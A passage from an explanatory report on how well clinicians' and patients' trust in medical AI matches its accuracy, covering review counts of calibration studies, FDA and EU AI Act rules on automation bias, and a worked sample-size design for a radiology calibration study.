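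A warning also has to appear when it is needed. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of a crisis line, but in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the banner appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it always appeared when the message described only the symptoms, but never when the message also included normal laboratory results, which were irrelevant to the danger. A user who had seen the banner before might be reassured by its absence, as a radiologist might be by an unmarked scan.

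### Trust in doctors who use AI

Many patients encounter diagnostic software only through their doctor. Longoni's team found that patients' resistance to AI disappeared when it only supported a human's decision, but later results are less favorable. *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* found that people trusted a doctor working alone most, a doctor using AI less, and AI alone least. Reis and colleagues, whose experiments are described in the dermatology paper that summarises Cadario's work, found that people trusted identical advice less when they believed an AI had helped a doctor write it.

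Some of the disagreement may be due to differences in what the AI does for the doctor. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. Average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features in images of the eye, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Participants were about equally willing to follow the doctor's advice either way.

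In a second experiment with 570 people, an AI that suggested a diagnosis reduced trust if the doctor looked at its output and the images together, but made no clear difference if the doctor examined the images first. Participants said they feared a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor. But in Pesapane's mammogram experiment, looking at the images first made little difference to accuracy, so a doctor who does so may gain patients' trust without making fewer mistakes.

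Patients may also think less of an expert who asks for help. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. The technician either worked with reference material, asked an AI for help, or had an AI that monitored the scan automatically. People rated the technician as more expert when the AI monitored the scan automatically than in the other two conditions. Mistakes lowered their opinion of the technician, even though the technician always corrected the mistakes and ended with a good scan. If real patients react the same way, an unsure technician has a reason not to ask the AI for help in front of a patient.

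Disagreement between the doctor and the software can hurt the doctor's reputation too. Shannon (2026, *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*) reports that people who talked to a simulated doctor about managing stress saw the doctor as lazier when an AI disagreed. Yet hospitals rely on doctors to overrule the software when its advice is bad.

These experiments did not measure how well doctors perform with AI, so they don't show whether patients are right to trust doctors less for using it. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists found more cancers with the software, so a woman who trusted them less because of it would have been mistaken. But patients in Swedish primary care had some reason to worry, because a computer's misreading of a heart tracing sometimes swayed the doctor.

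## Why so few studies in health care measure calibration

Few studies of trust in medical AI compare that trust with how well the AI performs. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) give the best count so far in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. They looked for studies in which people and AI worked together on a health care task.

### Six studies out of 140

Strong's team searched for work published between January 2015 and October 2025. From 17,463 records, they kept 140 studies, of which 88 concerned diagnosis and only 20 concerned screening or triage. Fifty-seven of the 140 explicitly measured trust, some in more than one way.

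| How researchers measured trust | Studies |
|---|---|
| Self-report, such as questionnaires | 41 |
| Interviews, focus groups and similar methods | 19 |
| Behavior, such as overriding the AI | 17 |
| Calibration metrics, such as the rate of appropriate trust | 6 |

Only 4% of all the studies, and 11% of those that measured trust, used a calibration metric. Many more studies (28) found higher trust or greater willingness to use the system. Strong and colleagues warn against treating such increases as evidence that clinicians rely on AI appropriately.

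Eleven studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but only six used a calibration metric, so at least five must have based this conclusion on something else. The review lists higher diagnostic accuracy among the supporting results, but accuracy can also rise because clinicians defer more to a good system, without judging its advice any better. More than six studies may have measured calibration if some of the 17 behavioral studies compared how clinicians responded to right and wrong advice.

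The reviewers classed 121 of the 140 studies as having positive results. A result could count as positive if it showed better performance, faster work or just greater acceptance by users.

Many questionnaires may not measure trust. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an argument by Schlicker and colleagues that most existing scales record how trustworthy a system seems rather than a person's attitude towards using it. Someone may think a health app untrustworthy and still follow its advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment in which people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. Their stated trust differed so much from their behavior that the researchers called the mismatch a "trust reliance paradox".

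### What other reviews counted

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 studies. Researchers assessed trust through interviews in 19 of them and through rating scales in five. None of the methods listed in the review compares trust with a system's accuracy. In one study, researchers interviewed 20 doctors and nurses about TREWS, the sepsis system from Johns Hopkins. The clinicians came to trust it by watching it over time and hearing colleagues recommend it. Knowing this would help a hospital introduce the system, but it does not show how much trust the system deserved.

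Half of the 40 studies that Mertz and colleagues reviewed discussed the need for people to trust AI enough to adopt it. Five reported that physicians trusted a system more when it matched their own judgment. If so, physicians trust a system less when it disagrees with them, which is when it could correct their mistakes.

The Vanderbilt University review of 45 studies is more encouraging, because 13 of them analysed right and wrong advice separately, which is the first step towards measuring calibration. The reviewers looked for experiments on AI-assisted decisions, whether or not the researchers had studied trust. Of the 45 studies, 33 measured clinicians' performance, 20 their attitudes and 18 their actions, but only five measured all three.

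| Review | Search ended | Studies | Closest thing to a calibration count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertz and colleagues | March 2024 | 40 | None given |
| Tun and colleagues | November 2024 | 27 | None among the listed methods |
| Vanderbilt University | May 2025 | 45 | 13 separated right from wrong advice |
| Strong and colleagues | October 2025 | 140 | 6 used calibration metrics |

The differences come partly from the search terms. Tun's team searched for "trust", "acceptance" or "perception", words that a paper on how often radiologists follow wrong suggestions might not use. Strong's team searched for phrases such as "human-AI collaboration", so they could easily have missed work by economists, such as the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal's team. The Vanderbilt reviewers used broader terms but required at least 30 participants, which rules out the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues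 (27 radiologists) and the prostate experiment by Chen and colleagues (eight).

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Researchers study trust in medical AI more than they used to. Jermutus, Kneale and colleagues (2022), in *Influences on User Trust in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, found only three studies of users' trust when they searched in November 2019.

Calibration studies have also become more common, but it is hard to say by how much. The 2023 survey of calibration research found two medical papers, and Strong's team found six studies with calibration metrics, but they used different criteria, so these figures do not establish a trend. Publication dates are better evidence, since several experiments with the most useful counts appeared in 2025 and 2026, including those on prostate scans and on CORA, the dermatology assistant that cites its sources. CORA's results came out too late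 for Strong's review.

Calibration studies probably remain a small share of trust research. Wong, Han and colleagues found that questionnaires still dominate research on medical AI, although more researchers now observe behavior. Researchers outside medicine also rely heavily on self-report. According to *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of several fields, 24 of 33 recent studies (73%) relied mainly on self-report, compared with 70% in an earlier review of work from 2011 to 2021. Causes specific to medicine therefore cannot fully explain why calibration studies are rare.

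### More trust as the goal

Researchers may rarely measure calibration because they think clinicians trust AI too little, and so see more trust as progress. Some researchers do think this. Tun's team, for example, set out to recommend ways of "enhancing" health care workers' trust, and warned that workers with too little trust may disregard AI's recommendations. But the team also wrote that trust is valuable only when the system is reliable, so they knew that more trust is not always better.

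The belief that clinicians trust AI too little may not stop researchers from measuring calibration. In the introduction to *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, the researchers blame slow adoption of AI partly on clinicians' trust. Yet they planted errors and compared trust with the quality of each recommendation. People who hold this belief have a good reason to run such a study, because it could prove them right.

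A related explanation is that developers and hospitals want people to use their systems, so they favor research on adoption. Interest in adoption is well documented. Mertz's team, for example, offered its review as a guide to "effective AI adoption". But this is evidence about what academic researchers write, and the reviews do not show that developers or hospitals steered anyone away from measuring calibration. Their influence is therefore conjecture. Comparing developer-funded studies with independent ones would be a fair test.

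### Practical obstacles

Studies of clinicians' calibration have to recruit clinicians, who are expensive and busy. The closest evidence on this comes from the Vanderbilt review, which excluded 222 papers at the final stage because they had too few participants. This was the most common reason for exclusion at that stage, which suggests that researchers often struggle to recruit 30 clinicians. The nurse study recruited 68 participants through a paid online panel, but nobody independently checked their licences.

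Cost cannot explain most of the gap, though, because researchers often pay for the clinicians and then do not calculate calibration. Of the 88 diagnostic studies in Strong's review, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 of those also reported how accurate the AI was alone. The researchers in those 36 studies already had clinicians' judgments, a reference standard and a measure of the AI's performance. If each clinician read the same cases with and without AI, the researchers could have counted how often clinicians stayed wrong when the AI was right, and how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's output, without collecting more data. The counts would be imperfect, since clinicians who read the same scan twice, weeks apart, sometimes change their minds even without AI.

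Judging by the same 36 studies, disputed reference standards can explain only part of why calibration is rarely measured. Disagreement about the right answer is an obstacle in sepsis and triage, and critics such as Piehl's group doubt that there is one right amount of trust to measure. This may be one reason triage studies are scarce. But if such disagreement were the main obstacle to measuring calibration, calibration metrics would be common in diagnosis, where researchers often have a reference standard.

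Another difficulty is that errors are rare. Twelve of the 45 studies in the Vanderbilt review used simulated AI, which let researchers control the advice. In the nurse study, researchers deliberately made 11 of every 21 recommendations wrong. Planting errors provides enough of them to study but makes the system unrealistically bad. Researchers cannot ethically plant errors in a working hospital, so the problem is much harder to avoid there. Only two of the review's 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

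Finally, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) can be calculated only if participants record a judgment before they see the advice. Among the 18 studies in the Vanderbilt review that measured clinicians' actions, seven measured whether clinicians switched decisions and eight measured only agreement with the AI. In the nurse study, which lacked a first judgment, participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). Some of those who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone, but nobody can tell how many. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the number of active rejections was slightly lower.

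Asking for a first judgment takes time but is not very difficult in an experiment. Researchers more plausibly leave it out because they are studying another question, such as whether AI improves accuracy. This explanation is also conjecture, since the reviews did not survey researchers about why they chose their measures.

### What regulators ask about users

Regulators have not ignored the people who use medical devices, although paying much closer attention to devices than to users could contribute to the gap. In 2021, the American, Canadian and British regulators agreed on ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, published in Britain as the MHRA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021). One principle calls for a focus on the performance of "the human-AI team".

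The three regulators later advised manufacturers on what to tell users, in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. This information includes the device's performance, its known biases and ways of failing, and any groups of patients poorly represented in its data. Doctors need it to calibrate their trust, but the regulators do not ask manufacturers to test whether doctors who receive it rely on the device more appropriately. They also write that transparency can foster trust and encourage adoption, but do not add that honest information about a poor device should reduce both.

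#### The FDA's test for decision-support software

In its guidance of January 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency deals with automation bias directly. The guidance explains which software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the FDA's oversight of devices. Software must meet four conditions to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
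- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision, not a patient's.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition and is always a device. A sepsis alert would probably fail the last condition, because the FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for urgent advice. The agency defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated suggestion, including failing to act because no prompt appeared, and says it increases when people must act quickly. But the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

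The last condition is about how much doctors rely on software, but developers can usually meet it without measuring reliance. The FDA recommends that they describe the software's purpose, data, methods and test results in plain language, and show relevant facts about the patient. They may need to test usability only "in some cases". This approach assumes that doctors who can check advice will avoid relying on it too much. But the physicians who used CORA could check its citations and still often abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

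#### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, explains that developers must also enable those people to be aware of automation bias. It criticizes the Act for concentrating on developers and not adequately addressing design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

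Awareness alone may also do little, since the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still adopted some of the errors planted in a chatbot's advice. A hospital would learn more by testing how often its doctors follow wrong advice than from a warning in the manual, but Article 14 does not require such a test.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the law firm CMS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The date for a triage system depends on which category it falls into.

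The gap existed before Article 14 applied, and Strong's search ended before the FDA issued its 2026 guidance, so neither can have caused the gap. None of these texts requires or recommends that developers compare users' reliance with a system's performance. It is a reasonable conjecture that such a requirement would have produced more calibration studies, since companies have little reason to pay for evidence that nobody demands. The texts also do not list all the evidence the FDA requests for particular devices, so its reviewers may sometimes ask how people use them.

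### The smallest study that would measure calibration

A basic calibration study needs only one group of clinicians. Suppose researchers want to know how well radiologists judge advice from software that detects bleeding in the skull and is right in 90% of cases. They run the software on 300 past scans that a panel of experts has already checked for bleeding. This yields about 30 real errors, so the researchers do not have to invent any.

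They then build a pool of 120 scans, with those 30 errors and 90 correct results. Some of the errors should be bleeds that the software failed to flag, because radiologists may respond differently to a missing flag than to a false one. Each radiologist reads 60 scans from the pool, 15 of which the software got wrong. For each scan, the radiologist gives an answer, sees the software's result and gives a final answer.

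Researchers should also ask each radiologist, before and after, how many of the 60 scans they expect the software to get right. The correct number is 45, so a radiologist who expects 57 trusts the software too much on these scans, and one who expects 35 trusts it too little. Researchers should tell the radiologists that the set contains more errors than usual, because their experience of the software at work could otherwise mislead them.

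#### How many clinicians it would take

If radiologists are right 80% of the time alone and their errors are independent of the software's, each will produce about 12 cases in which only the radiologist is right and 9 in which only the software is right. The first kind gives RSR and the second gives RAIR. To estimate either to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need about 96 independent decisions of that kind:

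1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² = 96

Decisions by the same radiologist are not independent, because some people are generally more willing to take advice. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of relevant decisions per person and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.1, the calculation for RAIR is:

96 × [1 + (9 − 1) × 0.1] = 173 decisions

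That takes about 20 radiologists making nine decisions each. Measuring RSR takes slightly fewer. If each scan took two minutes, the whole study would take 40 hours of radiologists' time.

To test whether an intervention such as an explanation improves calibration, researchers would need to randomly assign radiologists to see the software's results either alone or with explanations. With about 27 radiologists in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR) from 65% to 80%.

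| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How well do radiologists judge the advice? | Does an explanation help them judge it better? |
| Radiologists | 20 | 54 |
| Scans read | 1,200 | 3,240 |
| Radiologists' time | 40 hours | 108 hours |

These are rough minimums. If r were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the one-group study would need about 37 radiologists. Errors may also vary in how many people they mislead, from nearly everyone to no one, so a careful team would recruit more people and collect more errors. Both designs still need fewer participants than the median study in the Vanderbilt review, which had 86. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave calibration out of a study that already brings clinicians and AI together.

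Including extra errors reduces the number of radiologists needed for the one-group study only from about 28 to 20. Without them, the software would be wrong on only 10% of the scans, as in practice, so each radiologist would see only six errors, and researchers would need a larger pool of scans to include as many different errors. Whichever design they use, researchers would have to recalculate the results for the real error rate before advising a hospital whether its radiologists should defer more.

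A triage version would need more work on the reference standard. Experts could review the information the nurse had when each patient arrived and decide, without seeing the software's recommendation, whether the patient needed a doctor immediately. They should not judge from what happened later, because prompt treatment may have prevented an emergency. Where the experts disagreed, researchers would have to report the cases separately rather than exclude them, because these may be the patients for whom nurses most need advice.
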